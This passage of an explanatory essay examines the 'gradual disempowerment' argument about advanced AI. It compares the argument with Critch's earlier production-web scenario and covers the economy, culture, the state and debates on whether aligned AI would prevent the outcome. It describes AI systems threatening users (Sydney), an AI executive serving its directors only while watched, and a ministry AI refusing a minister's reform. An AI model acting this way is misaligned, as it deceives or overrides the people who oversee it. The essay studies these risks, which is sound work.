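The first can turn into the second without anyone's income falling. Suppose a family lives on $50,000 a year from its shares in AI companies and spends $20,000 of that on food, housing and heating. Over 20 years its income doubles to $100,000, and medical advice and entertainment become almost free. But automated companies bid for the same land and electricity, which raises the family's basic costs to $110,000, more than it can afford. Duvenaud thinks there could be a long and comfortable period before shortages of this kind appear. A family that owned enough land would gain from the higher prices, as long as the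 courts still upheld its title.

### Culture

People shape culture on purpose when they argue with a neighbour, teach a child or cancel a newspaper subscription. They also limit it without trying to, because beliefs, customs and stories have so far needed people to remember them and live long enough to pass them on. A belief that leads all its holders to stop eating, for example, soon dies out with them.

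This is a loose limit. Many ideas have led people into ruinous wars and still spread, because enough of their believers survived. But it rules out a culture that kills nearly everyone who holds it. Tom Davidson, who doubts much of the paper's larger case, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that culture has had to take forms that keep people productive, and therefore alive, and that this constraint would disappear once AI made human labour obsolete.

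AI systems can write stories, choose which ones people see, and keep people company. They can also read what other AI systems write. An idea could then spread among AI systems, and its survival would not depend on whether it was good for people.

Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a name that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes used for itself in 2023. In long conversations it declared its love for some users and threatened others. People posted the transcripts online and journalists wrote about them. Because AI companies collect training data from the web, later models could then imitate Sydney, including some that Microsoft had no part in building. No developer had set out to teach them this. It is a small example, though, and Sydney still depended mostly on people to spread it, who shared the transcripts because they found them funny or alarming.

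A more ordinary danger is that AI will get better at giving people what already harms them. 80,000 Hours imagines media companies using AI to make their material more and more addictive, until it changes what people want and eventually how they vote. A newspaper editor can already see that an enraging headline gets more clicks than a dull, accurate one, but she may still choose the dull one because she would be embarrassed to print the other. A system that selects headlines by clicks would choose the enraging one, and it can test thousands of headlines in a morning.

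In relative cultural disempowerment, people might have more good films and more attentive companions than ever, but AI systems would make most of the culture and determine which parts of it spread. Absolute disempowerment would require a culture that worked against people's survival. Duvenaud imagines a family living quietly on an acre of land while the society around it comes to regard this as "criminally decadent", because the same sunshine and electricity could run millions of virtual minds that it considers more deserving. This could happen without any hatred of people, as long as most of those whose opinions count thought the land could be put to better use.

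### The state

States also need citizens to fund them and serve in their armies, as Kulveit told CBS News in October 2026. The need for taxpayers could decline while a country grew richer. Suppose, for example, that the state taxes wages at 25% and profits at 10%, and that automation doubles the country's output but cuts total wages by two thirds.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
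| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages (25%) | 15 | 5 |
| Tax on profits (10%) | 4 | 18 |
| Total revenue | 19 | 23 |
| Workers' share of revenue | 79% | 22% |

After automation, the state is richer and needs its workers less. Before, a government that lost the workers' taxes would have only 4 left out of 19 and could hardly function. Now it would still have 18, almost as much as its entire revenue before automation.

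*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) repeats this reasoning and argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. In the example, raising the tax on profits to 25% would bring in 45, enough to pay for generous pensions, but workers would supply only 5 of the state's 50 in revenue, or 10%. A tax on AI can therefore support people who have lost their wages while making the state even less dependent on them for revenue.

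The calculation leaves out who owns the companies that pay the tax on profits. If millions of pensioners own them, the government still has reason to care what those people think. Governments also listen to people who don't fund them, because people without an income can vote and politicians compete for their votes.

However, votes count for less if a government can ignore the result of an election. A ruler who wants to stay in office after losing needs the obedience of soldiers and police officers, who may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their relatives. Kulveit and colleagues regard this dependence on human security forces as another source of implicit alignment, which automated weapons and surveillance could remove.

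People also do the everyday work of the law. Judges interpret it, officials apply it and lawyers challenge the officials. Any of them can object to an order, leak it to a journalist or carry it out slowly. If AI systems did this work, a citizen might get a faster and more consistent answer about her planning application. But the rules could become so intricate that she couldn't understand the answer, or dispute it without using another AI system. 80,000 Hours describes officials who want to change how a public service works but no longer understand its software well enough to do so.

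Duvenaud thinks people could also lose some of their civil liberties. Governments let people move around and run their own affairs partly because the economy stops if they can't get to work. Governments can also tolerate protests because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he argues, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse. Wiblin points out that people would have more time to make trouble than ever before, and AI systems to help them do it, so they might seem to be gaining political power. Duvenaud replies that this is why governments would crack down. He may be right, but a government that feared so many active citizens might instead give them what they asked for.

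In relative political disempowerment, citizens might receive excellent services from a state they had little power to change. Elections could go on as usual, with all parties offering much the same programme because competition with other countries left them no choice. In absolute disempowerment, people could not rely on the state to keep them safe or protect the property they lived on, and could not make it help them.

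### How trouble in one system spreads to the others

People could, in principle, use the systems that still serve them to repair one that no longer does. They might vote for laws that protect jobs, or refuse to buy from companies that dismiss their workers. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why this might fail.

Influence between systems can support human values or undermine them. The mining company can use the same lobbyists and advertisements to campaign for a clean river or for permission to poison it. When the company depended on miners who drank from the river, it had some reason to want the water clean. Once it no longer depends on them, it can still buy as much political influence as before, and probably more, because automation has raised its profits. The lay summary of *Position*, the conference version, describes the resulting loop, in which companies use their growing wealth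 to shape policy and public opinion in favour of replacing people, which makes them wealthier still.

Using one system to protect another also shifts the burden onto the system doing the protecting. Suppose the villagers respond to the layoffs by winning a law that gives every resident a share of the mine's profits. Their incomes are safe for now. But the company used to pay them because it couldn't mine the copper without them. Now they depend on the government to keep collecting the money against the company's wishes, long after the government has stopped needing their taxes. They may try to keep the government committed by raising their children to believe that nobody should ever touch the payments, but then they depend on that belief surviving a generation of the company's advertising.

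Duvenaud adds that people who live on such payments may turn against each other. If everyone lives on a share of a fixed fund, a larger payment to one group means a smaller payment to another, so each group gains by silencing the rest. Workers who produce their own wealth, by contrast, can usually succeed without making their neighbours poorer. Duvenaud concedes that recipients could instead join forces to demand a larger fund.

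Finally, the same incentives act on the economy, the state and culture. A bank, a tax office and a newspaper can all find, within the same few years, that AI is cheaper and faster than their staff. The three systems are therefore much more likely to fail together, which would leave people no healthy system with which to repair the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a one in three chance of drifting badly away from people. If the chances were independent, all three would drift in only one case in 27. If a single cause decided all three, they would all drift in one case in three.

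Jedlička objects that the paper includes only feedback that makes the danger worse. He expects AI to provoke organised resistance and serious social conflict, and countries to respond in different ways, so the trend might split or reverse. He cites Roland, a historian of warfare, who says that an invention opens a door but people still decide whether to walk through it. The objection is fair to the paper's overall picture, in which people lose influence without much of a fight, but less fair to the three reasons above, which explain why attempts to resist might fail. Neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues measure how strong the resistance would be compared with the pressures. Timing probably matters a great deal, since miners can stop a mine by striking the year before the machines arrive but not the year after. Jedlička's alternative is not especially reassuring, because he thinks the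 expectation of advanced AI could itself cause the worst upheavals.

### Why aligning each AI system would not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. By the end of the story about the valley, one AI system might manage the mine exactly as its shareholders wish, another might collect exactly the taxes the law requires, and a third might write the articles readers choose to read. None of them has lied to its principal or disobeyed an instruction. The people of the valley have still lost their jobs and most of their influence over the government, and the company is deciding whether to keep the road open.

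The paper does not say that this kind of alignment is unnecessary. If the system running the mine ignored the mine's shareholders as well as the villagers, people would have even less control. The paper proposes some measures that might slow gradual disempowerment, but according to the lay summary, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The lay summary also says that the process could plausibly end in human extinction, because the loss of influence would be global and permanent and because people need a substantial share of the world's resources to flourish. There is much less agreement about how likely this is. Duvenaud puts the chance that humanity loses much of what it values by 2100 at 70 to 80%, while 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is. Duvenaud accepts that keeping people alive might be very cheap for a machine economy hundreds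 or thousands of times the size of today's economy, and he calls this one of the "fuzzier parts" of the story.

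## Which parts of the argument are new?

When Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, Critch had been warning for more than four years about an economy that stops needing people. He described the danger with Krueger in 2020, illustrated it in 2021 with a story about a "production web", and used that story again with Stuart Russell in 2023. The table compares this earlier argument with the 2025 paper's.

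| | Earlier argument (2020–2023) | Gradual disempowerment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | Competition, mostly between companies but also between countries | Competition, plus reasons to automate that don't require a rival, such as lower costs or more obedient officials |
| What fails | Rivals can't agree to slow down, and outsiders bear the harm | Institutions stop needing people, who then lose their hold over them |
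| Who the AI systems serve | Many principals, usually competing companies | Companies, governments and individual users |
| Domains covered | Mainly production and trade, with some attention to war and regulation | The economy, culture and the state, and their effects on one another |
| Must any AI misbehave? | No, although the companies in the production web end up with goals that nobody can read | No |
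| How the end state arrives | A machine economy uses up or destroys what people need to live | People lose influence over several systems at once, and may eventually be unable to feed themselves |
| Remedy | Enforceable agreements, regulation, less competitive pressure and a continuing economic role for people | Measurement, limits on AI, stronger democratic processes and research on aligning whole societies |

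In the earlier argument, a company automates because its rivals will overtake it if it doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues agree, and they expect countries to compete this way too, but they also describe pressures that would exist without any rivals. A ruler with no foreign enemies might still prefer AI officials because they don't take bribes, build a following or refuse orders on grounds of conscience. A lonely man might talk to an AI companion every evening because it is more patient than anyone he knows, and he would want it even if the companies that sell companions stopped competing.

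The two papers also consider different outcomes. Critch and Krueger left out futures in which people survive without flourishing, partly to avoid arguing about which futures those are. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss if people could no longer direct the economy, even if nobody became poorer. A reader could therefore accept much of their case while doubting its least certain step, that people without influence will eventually be unable to stay alive. But Kulveit and colleagues then have to persuade readers that a rich but powerless humanity would be a catastrophe, whereas nobody needs persuading that extinction would be one.

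### The case for a restatement

David Krueger is the only person who co-wrote both ARCHES and the 2025 paper. This is only weak evidence that parts of the 2025 argument are not new, since an author can have new ideas in a later paper. Stronger evidence comes from the 2025 paper's review of earlier work, which lists the risk categories in Critch and Russell's TASRA and says that one of them "matches ours".

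The passage after this remark comes from an analysis of the production web. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) describe how that story begins with competitive pressure, continues with a failure to agree on slowing down, and ends with automated companies that have no commercial reason to protect people.

That last step is what *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) calls the loss of implicit alignment, applied to companies. Critch and Krueger made the same point in 2020, writing that humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over a self-sufficient machine economy. As a remedy, they proposed finding ways to keep people economically relevant.

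Even some of the vocabulary is the same. Critch and Russell tell a story in which employers use an algorithm to predict whether applicants will be arrested. The algorithm rejects innocent people who resemble past offenders. Some of those rejected steal because they can't find work, and their arrests appear to confirm the predictions. Critch and Russell then claim that all of humanity could become "similarly disempowered", and use the production web to explain how.

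Soon after the 2025 paper came out, a critic objected online that other researchers had already answered a similar claim, and linked to replies that Christiano and another researcher had made to Critch's 2021 post. Those replies concern whether companies would still serve their owners if their AI systems were aligned. A co-author of the 2025 paper answered that the replies addressed something slightly different, because most AI systems will work for institutions, and institutions serve people less reliably than they seem to. The shared objection is weaker evidence than the remark about TASRA that the 2025 paper restates an earlier argument. Both arguments conclude that aligning each AI system isn't enough, so anyone who rejects that conclusion will object to both, even if the reasoning behind them is different.

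Some later summaries also make gradual disempowerment look like the production web by leaving out parts of the argument. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional, "multi-agent" risk. Its diagram, based on the 2025 gradual disempowerment scenario, follows only the economic route, in which AI displaces workers who then can't afford to live. A reader who knew only this version could reasonably mistake it for the production web with less detail about the factories.

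The economic part of the argument seems mostly to restate earlier work. Critch and his co-authors had already explained why an automated economy might stop serving people, and Kulveit and colleagues add detail about wages, consumer spending and the price of land.

### The case for something new

In the production web, people lose their leverage late, after the automated companies no longer need them. Kulveit and colleagues also use this leverage to explain the past, claiming that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they couldn't run without people. If that is true, the danger extends to any institution that could replace its people, including a court or a church, even one outside a web of automated companies.

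Critch and Russell also worry about dependence in the opposite direction. They fear that people could come to need AI too much to shut it down, even if it started to harm them. They compare humanity to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and must then spend their lives protecting the trees. The 2025 argument doesn't require people to depend on AI. An old man who grows his own vegetables and has never used a computer could still lose his pension, his vote and the title to his garden if the state stopped needing people like him.

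The claim about dependence is new to the debate about AI catastrophe, but it has a longer history elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, a sociologist and historian, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive partly because they relied on their citizens. They also cite work from the 1980s on states that depend on oil revenue. They describe their own contribution fairly modestly, as generalising earlier research that studied the effects of AI on the economy or on culture separately.

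Governments have a much larger role in the 2025 argument. In the production web, they are mostly regulators who fall behind. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the RAAP idea, commented (as tkgilbert) that it was about a principled relationship between markets and states. So the earlier writers did consider the state, but they mainly asked whether it could control the companies. Kulveit and colleagues ask why the state would want to control them once machines did its work and it no longer needed its citizens' taxes.

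Culture hardly appears in the earlier argument. In the closest passage in ARCHES, Critch and Krueger thought discussion of AI risk could suffer if the subject became tied to a political party or sounded too much like science fiction. The 2025 paper treats culture as something that AI systems could take over. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people took decades to learn to recognise spam and resist addictive websites. They expect AI to produce subtler versions of these problems faster than people can learn to deal with them. Avoiding AI could also become lonely. If a teenager's friends all use AI systems to make songs and jokes for one another, she would miss most of the conversation by refusing to use one.

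The paper compares the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, and have strengthened ties between tribes. Yet these cultures have little influence over the states around them. Human culture could similarly flourish while becoming marginal. The production web has no counterpart to this.

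Finally, the 2025 paper explains how a loss of influence in one system could spread to the others. Earlier writers had part of this idea. Critch and Russell warn that an AI industry could become as hard to regulate as the oil industry, which has interfered with its regulators in many countries. In their example, an industry influences the state. Kulveit and colleagues trace influence between the systems in every direction, and add that trying to repair one system can weaken another.

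Jedlička criticizes the paper but regards its treatment of several social domains as a real contribution. He gives the same credit to Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whose work Kulveit and colleagues cite. She describes how manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms from AI could accumulate until a further shock makes society collapse. Kulveit and colleagues were therefore not the first to connect several domains. But their scenario doesn't require a collapse, since trains could keep running and the economy could keep growing while people lost the ability to change either.

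### Two cases that separate the arguments

Suppose a country has two large freight companies. Each would rather keep its human drivers, but fears that the other will replace its drivers first. They sign a pact to keep their drivers for 20 years, with fines so large that neither is tempted to break it.

Meanwhile, the government now gets nine tenths of its revenue from automated data centres it owns, and machines do most of its policing. The drivers still have jobs, but the government could manage without their taxes and doesn't need their children as police officers.

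The earlier argument predicts no harm from competition here, because the rivals have made the kind of agreement that the companies in the production web never made. The 2025 argument still predicts that the drivers will gradually lose influence over the government, which might let their schools decay or ignore an election it lost. The pact may not last either, because the court that enforces it is part of a government with less and less reason to care about drivers.

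This may not be a bargaining failure, even between the government and its citizens, because the government may be content with the outcome. In a bargaining failure, everyone would prefer some other outcome, as the two insurers would both have preferred to keep human review.

Suppose the government and the citizens can produce 100 together, while the government alone could produce 20 and the citizens alone could produce nothing. Cooperating then gains them 80. If they divide this gain equally, a common assumption in bargaining theory, the government ends up with 60 and the citizens with 40.

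Automation then raises their joint output to 200, but the government could now produce 190 alone. Cooperation adds only 10, so splitting that gain equally leaves the government with 195 and the citizens with 5. The two sides reach an agreement and waste nothing in both cases, but the citizens' share falls from 40 to 5 because the government can now do nearly as well without them.

In the second case, two companies use AI systems to design pesticides. Each needs its 10,000 employees and depends on farmers to buy its products, and the state depends on everyone's taxes. Both companies would like to test their new pesticides for another year, but a company that waits will lose this season's orders. Neither can check what the other is doing, so they can't make an agreement that either would trust. Both start selling early, the pesticides kill the bees as well as the pests, and the harvest fails.

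The earlier argument predicts this harm because it is a bargaining failure that also hurts people outside the two companies. The 2025 claim about dependence does not predict it, because the companies and the state still need people. But Kulveit and colleagues allow for such harm. They acknowledge that societies which depended on people have committed genocide, and claim only that systems which fail to meet basic needs eventually collapse. They also argue that AI may pursue existing bad incentives more effectively, which describes the pesticide companies fairly well, but that part of their argument does not depend on the claim that being needed protects people.

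The two arguments describe different problems, and a country could solve one and still have the other. The production web contains both, since competition first drives people out of the companies and the companies then stop needing them. So "Gradual Disempowerment" could say that the production web matched its own scenario while also making a claim that goes beyond the production web.

A defender of the restatement view could still reasonably ask why the government in the first case stopped needing its workers. If it automated to keep up with a rival country, then competition caused the problem, and a pact that included governments might have prevented it. The first case is fully separate from the earlier argument only if governments would automate that far without a rival, to save money or to have more obedient officials. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect this but don't estimate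 how strong those reasons would be on their own.

### What the later argument leaves out

The 2025 paper covers more of society than the earlier work, but it is less precise about the parties. It has no equivalent of the two insurers' choice, which shows what each would gain by breaking an agreement and how large a fine would stop it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't, say that limits will need international coordination, and list bargaining tools among possible remedies. But they don't work out which parties, or how many, would have to agree, what each would give up, or how the others would detect cheating.

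Critch, by contrast, treated this as the central problem. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, he described preventing harmful processes as a problem of mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. He identified a field that might help but did not solve the problem.

Gradual Disempowerment also drops Critch and Krueger's classification of delegation by the number of people and AI systems involved. Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to decide claims for disability benefits. The minister wants to spend less, her officials want fewer appeals, and a claimant wants his money. Critch and Krueger would call this multi/single delegation and ask which of these people can understand the system, instruct it and switch it off. Gradual Disempowerment would describe it as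 people losing influence to the system. That description treats human influence as a single quantity, which hides that the minister gains influence and the claimant loses it if the system faithfully does what she wants.

This omission is awkward because one of the 2025 paper's own proposals is to develop AI delegates that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. If millions of people had such delegates, that would be multi/multi delegation, and all the earlier questions would apply again. For example, two neighbours' delegates might fight over a planning application as hard as the neighbours would have, but much faster.

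*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for someone interested only in military systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) partly provides one. It represents effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence. But it does not specify how that influence is divided among people, so a dictatorship and a democracy might receive the same score.

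### From lost influence to lost skills

By October 2026, press coverage had stretched the term "gradual disempowerment" to cover effects on individual minds. CBS News used it to include the loss of skills, creativity and critical thinking by people who leave too much to AI. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS that people who stop practising a skill lose it, and then can't step in when the AI system fails. She recommends "strategic friction", which means deliberately requiring people to do some of the work themselves.

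This worry is reasonable, but Critch and Krueger had already listed it, as "human enfeeblement", separately from the loss of economic power. They feared that people who had grown weaker would mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations, and they suggested tracking abilities such as literacy, numeracy and attention span.

A surgeon could keep all her skills and still lose her influence because the hospital has machines that operate better and no longer needs her. Another surgeon might forget how to operate but keep much of his influence, because the law requires his signature before every operation and his union can tell him not to sign. Mitchell's advice would help the second surgeon's patients if the machine broke down, but it would not make the hospital need the first surgeon again.

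Lost skills can still contribute to lost influence. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes institutions that hand decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive. People's abilities then decline from lack of use until they can no longer challenge the decisions, which makes the change irreversible. Loss of ability is one cause of disempowerment in this account, but much of the press coverage now treats it as part of the definition.

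*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, distinguishes the two levels and suggests how one could lead to the other. It uses the term "situational disempowerment" for what happens to people in their dealings with an assistant. It argues that people with assistants will compete with people without them before AI systems compete with people directly. Suppose one newspaper columnist lets an assistant choose her opinions and publishes five columns a day, while another thinks for himself and publishes one. If editors pay by the column, the first will earn more, others will do the same as her, and readers will get more opinions that no columnist really holds. But if editors and readers value a columnist's own judgement enough to pay more for it, the slower writer may keep his job.

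## Would it still happen if every AI did what its user wanted?

Critch, and later Kulveit and colleagues, claimed that people could lose control of society even if each AI system served its principal well. Critics replied that a system that really served its principal would warn her that she was losing control and help her keep it. If she lost control anyway, they said, the system wasn't aligned. The two sides argued about this in 2021 and again in 2025, mostly in comments under each other's posts, and neither persuaded the other.

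### The automated chief executive

Critch posted the production web story on 31 March 2021. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objected that the management assistants in it were misaligned with the companies' owners in the ordinary way. Christiano made the same objection. He described a case in which an aligned AI system is chief executive of one of the companies, and the company goes on building factories while its shareholders run out of food and clean air. He asked which of the system's decisions harmed the shareholders, and why it made that decision.

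Christiano considered two possible answers himself. The chief executive might have handed over to an unaligned successor, but that would be a failure of alignment. Or it might have had to reinvest nearly all the profits to keep up with rivals, but he said it could do that and still let the shareholders decide how to spend the money later. He also expected an aligned chief executive to explain to the board where things were heading.

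Critch answered that by then the board would have stopped holding such meetings. For example, a cement company's directors might meet their automated chief executive every Monday. One week they tell it not to buy a quarry above the town's reservoir, and a rival whose directors never meet buys the quarry within the hour. The directors cut the meetings to one a month, and later to one a year. The chief executive warns them that it will make more decisions they dislike, and they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the other boards would stop cutting meetings, but they never reach an agreement. Critch thought competition law was one obstacle to an agreement, since it restricts what rival companies may agree to do.

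Christiano did not accept that this chief executive was aligned. In his view, a chief executive that serves the directors only while they are checking, and knows that its other decisions will eventually kill them, is a typical case of what alignment research is supposed to prevent.

Another commenter suggested that the two men had different ideas of how hard the checks would be. If a few people can fix the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and the company gave up the checks because even that delay had become too long. If the checks take a large part of the effort of training the system, it was badly misaligned from the start.

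Christiano's question also assumes that a company serves its shareholders by serving their financial interests, but another commenter pointed out that it may not. For example, a woman who owns shares in the cement works beside her home can get richer while its dust ruins her lungs. An AI chief executive that faithfully raised the share price would be harming her, though Christiano could reply that it should have asked her what she wanted.

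### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He preferred to treat it as a quantity, such as 0.9999 out of 1. He warned against rounding that up to 1, because 1 to the power of a million is still 1, while 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to a million losses in a row, each taken from what the last one left. That could happen if AI systems design their own successors. Suppose each new AI chief executive keeps 99.99% of what its predecessor preserved of the owners' wishes. After a century, about 89% survives if the company replaces its chief executive every month (1,200 replacements), but less than 3% survives if it does so every day.

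If a million companies instead operate side by side, and each serves its owners 99.99% as well as it could, the owners as a whole lose 0.01%. They would lose the same share with any number of companies. The 99.99% figure would be frightening only if any one company's failure could ruin everybody. It would then be the chance that a given company is safe, and there would be almost no chance that all million were.

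Successive losses also stop accumulating if somebody corrects them. Critch considered whether a sufficiently well-aligned system would tend to correct itself, but doubted that people could rely on this, partly because it might depend on how other parties were bargaining. His argument is therefore strongest when companies replace their systems quickly and have stopped checking them.

Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment but thought it changed nothing. In his view, the systems in Critch's story know they could do something much better for their owners and don't do it, so he would rate their alignment far below 0.9999.

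A defender of the 2025 paper gave a stronger example. An obedient AI system might tell its owner that it can build a successor that will beat her competitors but has only a 90% chance of being aligned, and she might accept. If she and later owners accept seven such offers in total, the chance that the latest system is still aligned is 48%. No system disobeys or deceives its owner, at least until a successor turns out to be misaligned.

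### What it costs to keep human values

Christiano doubted the production web mainly because he thought it would cost a competitor very little to keep caring about people. Suppose the average household saves 99% of its income, while one family saves only 95% and spends the rest on living well. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the family's share of the world's wealth will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the family loses only about a third of its share and ends up nearly 7,000 times richer than it began.

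He added that taxes usually move much more than this from savers to spenders. He also cited Carl Shulman's argument that preserving human values would reduce efficiency very little, even over cosmic timescales.

A critic of the 2025 paper made a similar point about survival, estimating that feeding everyone would cost around 1% of world output. Someone replied that people want more than food, and that keeping them as comfortable as they are now would take roughly all of today's output. Both can be right, and if the economy grew 100-fold, today's entire output would be 1% of the new total. The difficult period would come before most of that growth, when supporting people was still expensive and machines could already do much of their work.

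Critch agreed that the cost would be tiny in the long run but worried about this early period. He imagined two countries that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group of businesses begins to pursue growth for its own sake and makes the country slightly more productive each year. No single step is large enough to alarm the government. By the time the country starts to threaten its neighbour, its own leaders can no longer restrain these businesses, and the neighbour lets similar ones grow to keep up.

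Christiano asked why those businesses would win, since a family that wants to build hospitals in 50 years has as much reason to invest now as a company that wants only to grow. Critch replied that simple goals are easier to share. Growth-seeking businesses in both countries could cooperate better than the two countries could, and they would be the easiest for the neighbour to copy. He drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, that groups with unified values coordinate better.

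Christiano wanted an example of this cooperation. He argued that an American manufacturer would lose money and shrink if it gave its methods to a Chinese one, but would be doing what its owners wanted if it sold them for a good price. Critch answered that highly automated companies would be quick and inventive negotiators, so two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But companies can make a deal like that without sharing any goal. And if their AI systems negotiate so well, it is less clear why those systems couldn't also negotiate an agreement to protect the companies' owners.

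### Could the AI systems make the deal themselves?

Kosoy proposed in 2021 that people who have aligned AI systems could ask them to design better ways of cooperating, so researchers might not need to do it in advance. She also thought the systems would have a reason to modify themselves to cooperate if each saw even a small chance that the others would do the same. She thought it plausible that solving single/single alignment (aligning one AI system with one person) would solve most of the cooperation problem too, but wanted more research before relying on it.

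Her argument applies to the two insurers and their honest advisers. Each insurer earns 7 million a year when neither has human review of claims, but each would earn 10 million if both had it. A's adviser could publish a rule that A will keep human review if B follows the same rule, and otherwise drop it. A still earns 7 million if B ignores the rule, and earns 10 million if B adopts it. Even a 1% chance that B will adopt it raises A's expected profit to 7.03 million, so a loyal adviser should recommend the rule.

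The deal then needs verification, because B could publish the same rule, secretly drop its reviewers and earn 12 million. Suppose an inspection would catch B with probability *d*, and A would then drop its reviewers too, leaving B with only 7 million. B can expect 12 − 5*d* million from cheating and 10 million from honesty, so cheating pays if the inspection catches it less than 40% of the time. Software may be easier to inspect than a human negotiator's intentions, but B has commercial reasons to keep its code private, and A has to know that the code it inspected is the code B is running.

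Someone must also enforce the deal after both insurers sign it. While A keeps its reviewers, B can gain 2 million by dropping its own. If a regulator detects only half of such violations, the fine must exceed 4 million to remove the temptation. Countries have no regulator above them. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, suggests a substitute in which American and Chinese AI systems jointly design another system whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty.

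The insurers also have to agree on how to split the gain. Together they earn 20 million with human review and 14 million without it, so a deal would give them an extra 6 million to divide through side payments. If each adviser insists on 5 of the 6 million, the deal fails and both insurers stay at 7 million. This can happen even if the advisers, who are loyal, understand the situation perfectly. An even split looks obvious here only because the two companies are identical. If A had twice as many customers, its adviser could argue for two thirds of the gain and B's for half.

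A co-author of the 2025 paper gave this as a reason even well-advised elites might fail to coordinate, since there is usually no clearly correct way to share the gains from cooperating. Another co-author imagined rival communities in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to commit to demands they can't withdraw. He said he wasn't certain that aligned representatives would fail, and that it depended on whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone becomes smarter together.

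Shulman was more optimistic because he thought only a few parties would have to agree. In 2021, he noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force everyone else to slow down, and could afford to. Honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that an uncontrolled race would kill them personally. He thought the problem was more like avoiding nuclear war, which leaders have managed so far, than slowing climate change. The 2026 attempts to agree on a slower pace of AI development are an early test of his optimism.

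Critch still put the chance at 10% or more that, during this century, two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Both figures are personal judgements. Shulman thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers. He expected that most of the danger would go away if AI systems were trying to help people and would not lie to them or murder them.

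Another commenter adapted Critch's story of a war set off by a false alarm. In this version, the AI systems are mostly loyal but worse at military strategy than both governments think, and they sincerely recommend the automatic threats of retaliation. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over nuclear decisions to such poor strategists, and expected any AI system that powerful to forecast the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system excel at many other tasks and assume it was good at military strategy too.

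A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post about a world where many parties have AI systems that follow orders, makes a similar argument. The commenter expects every major party to have superhuman advice, and thinks a well-designed system would object if it foresaw that an order would lead to disaster. Such an objection would help parties that don't realise they are heading for disaster, but it would help the insurers less, because their advisers can already explain why both will lose money.

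### Who is the AI system aligned with?

In 2025 the critics again said they could accept that there was a danger if alignment failed or if aligned systems were much more expensive than unaligned ones. Otherwise, they expected people to ask for advice. A company's directors, for example, could ask whether they would still control the company in ten years before giving an AI system more authority over it. One critic thought powerful people were too savvy to sign away their power and would keep it for selfish reasons, without needing to coordinate.

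A co-author answers that most AI systems will work for institutions. His answer depends on his view that leaders have little power now. He thinks even a prime minister or chief executive mainly serves the institution he appears to run, in return for status and money. An AI system could serve the same institution without serving its leader. Suppose a health minister asks her ministry's AI system whether she is losing control of the ministry. It might tell her that she is, and that only sweeping government reform would let her regain it. But it might refuse to help with the reform, because the reform could break the law and other government systems are monitoring its answers.

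In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the danger need either misaligned AI or a few people taking power. Kulveit replied with a British example. The tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and it and its predecessors have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a large say in this work and could use the money. Officials still collect it in his name, but he no longer has any real say.

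Another commenter thought the comparison supported the opposite conclusion, because English kings didn't lose their powers quietly. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters overthrew James II, and later kings gave way knowing what had happened to those two. If AI systems took power like that, it would look much more like an ordinary AI takeover. This is a good objection to the idea that rulers don't notice they are losing power. It is weaker against the example itself, because the tax office kept working throughout and nobody had to rebel against it.

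Davidson asked why the state's leaders wouldn't notice that its AI systems were loyal to the state and change the systems' goals. He added that systems serving the state should pursue its official aims, which include protecting its people. Kulveit saw two possibilities. If government AI systems serve the state in general, officials will end up rubber-stamping their decisions. If they serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship, which its citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Who ends up holding power would then depend partly on who won that fight.

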